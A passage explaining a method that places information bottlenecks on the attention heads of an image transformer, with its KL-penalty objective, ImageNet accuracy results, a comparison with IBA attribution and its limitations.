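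$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \Delta)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the original update, $q$ is the distribution of the code, and the sum covers all heads and patches. Unlike IBA's mask, this encoder can recode the update as a shorter message, as in the bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues.

Only attention moves information between patches, so $\beta$ controls how much the model can combine evidence from different parts of the image. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, a model without attention reached 69.2% accuracy and an ordinary one reached 78.2%. Allowing about one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two points over the model without attention, and allowing one nat per patch added about two more. With $\beta = 0$, the model came within about a point of the ordinary one, so the bottlenecks lower accuracy slightly even when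 nothing limits the information passing through them.

When the penalty is high, only a few heads send any information, and researchers can study them individually. A head that sends zero bits contributes nothing that depends on the image, because the model makes its actual predictions with the bottlenecks in place, whereas IBA's zeros apply only to a noisy copy of the network.

However, the user has to train a new model and accept some loss of accuracy. The information each head sends also isn't an attribution to the input, because a patch's activations in later layers already contain information from other patches. Murphy's experiment covers one small image model. A language model would be a harder test because it depends on attention to relate words to each other.
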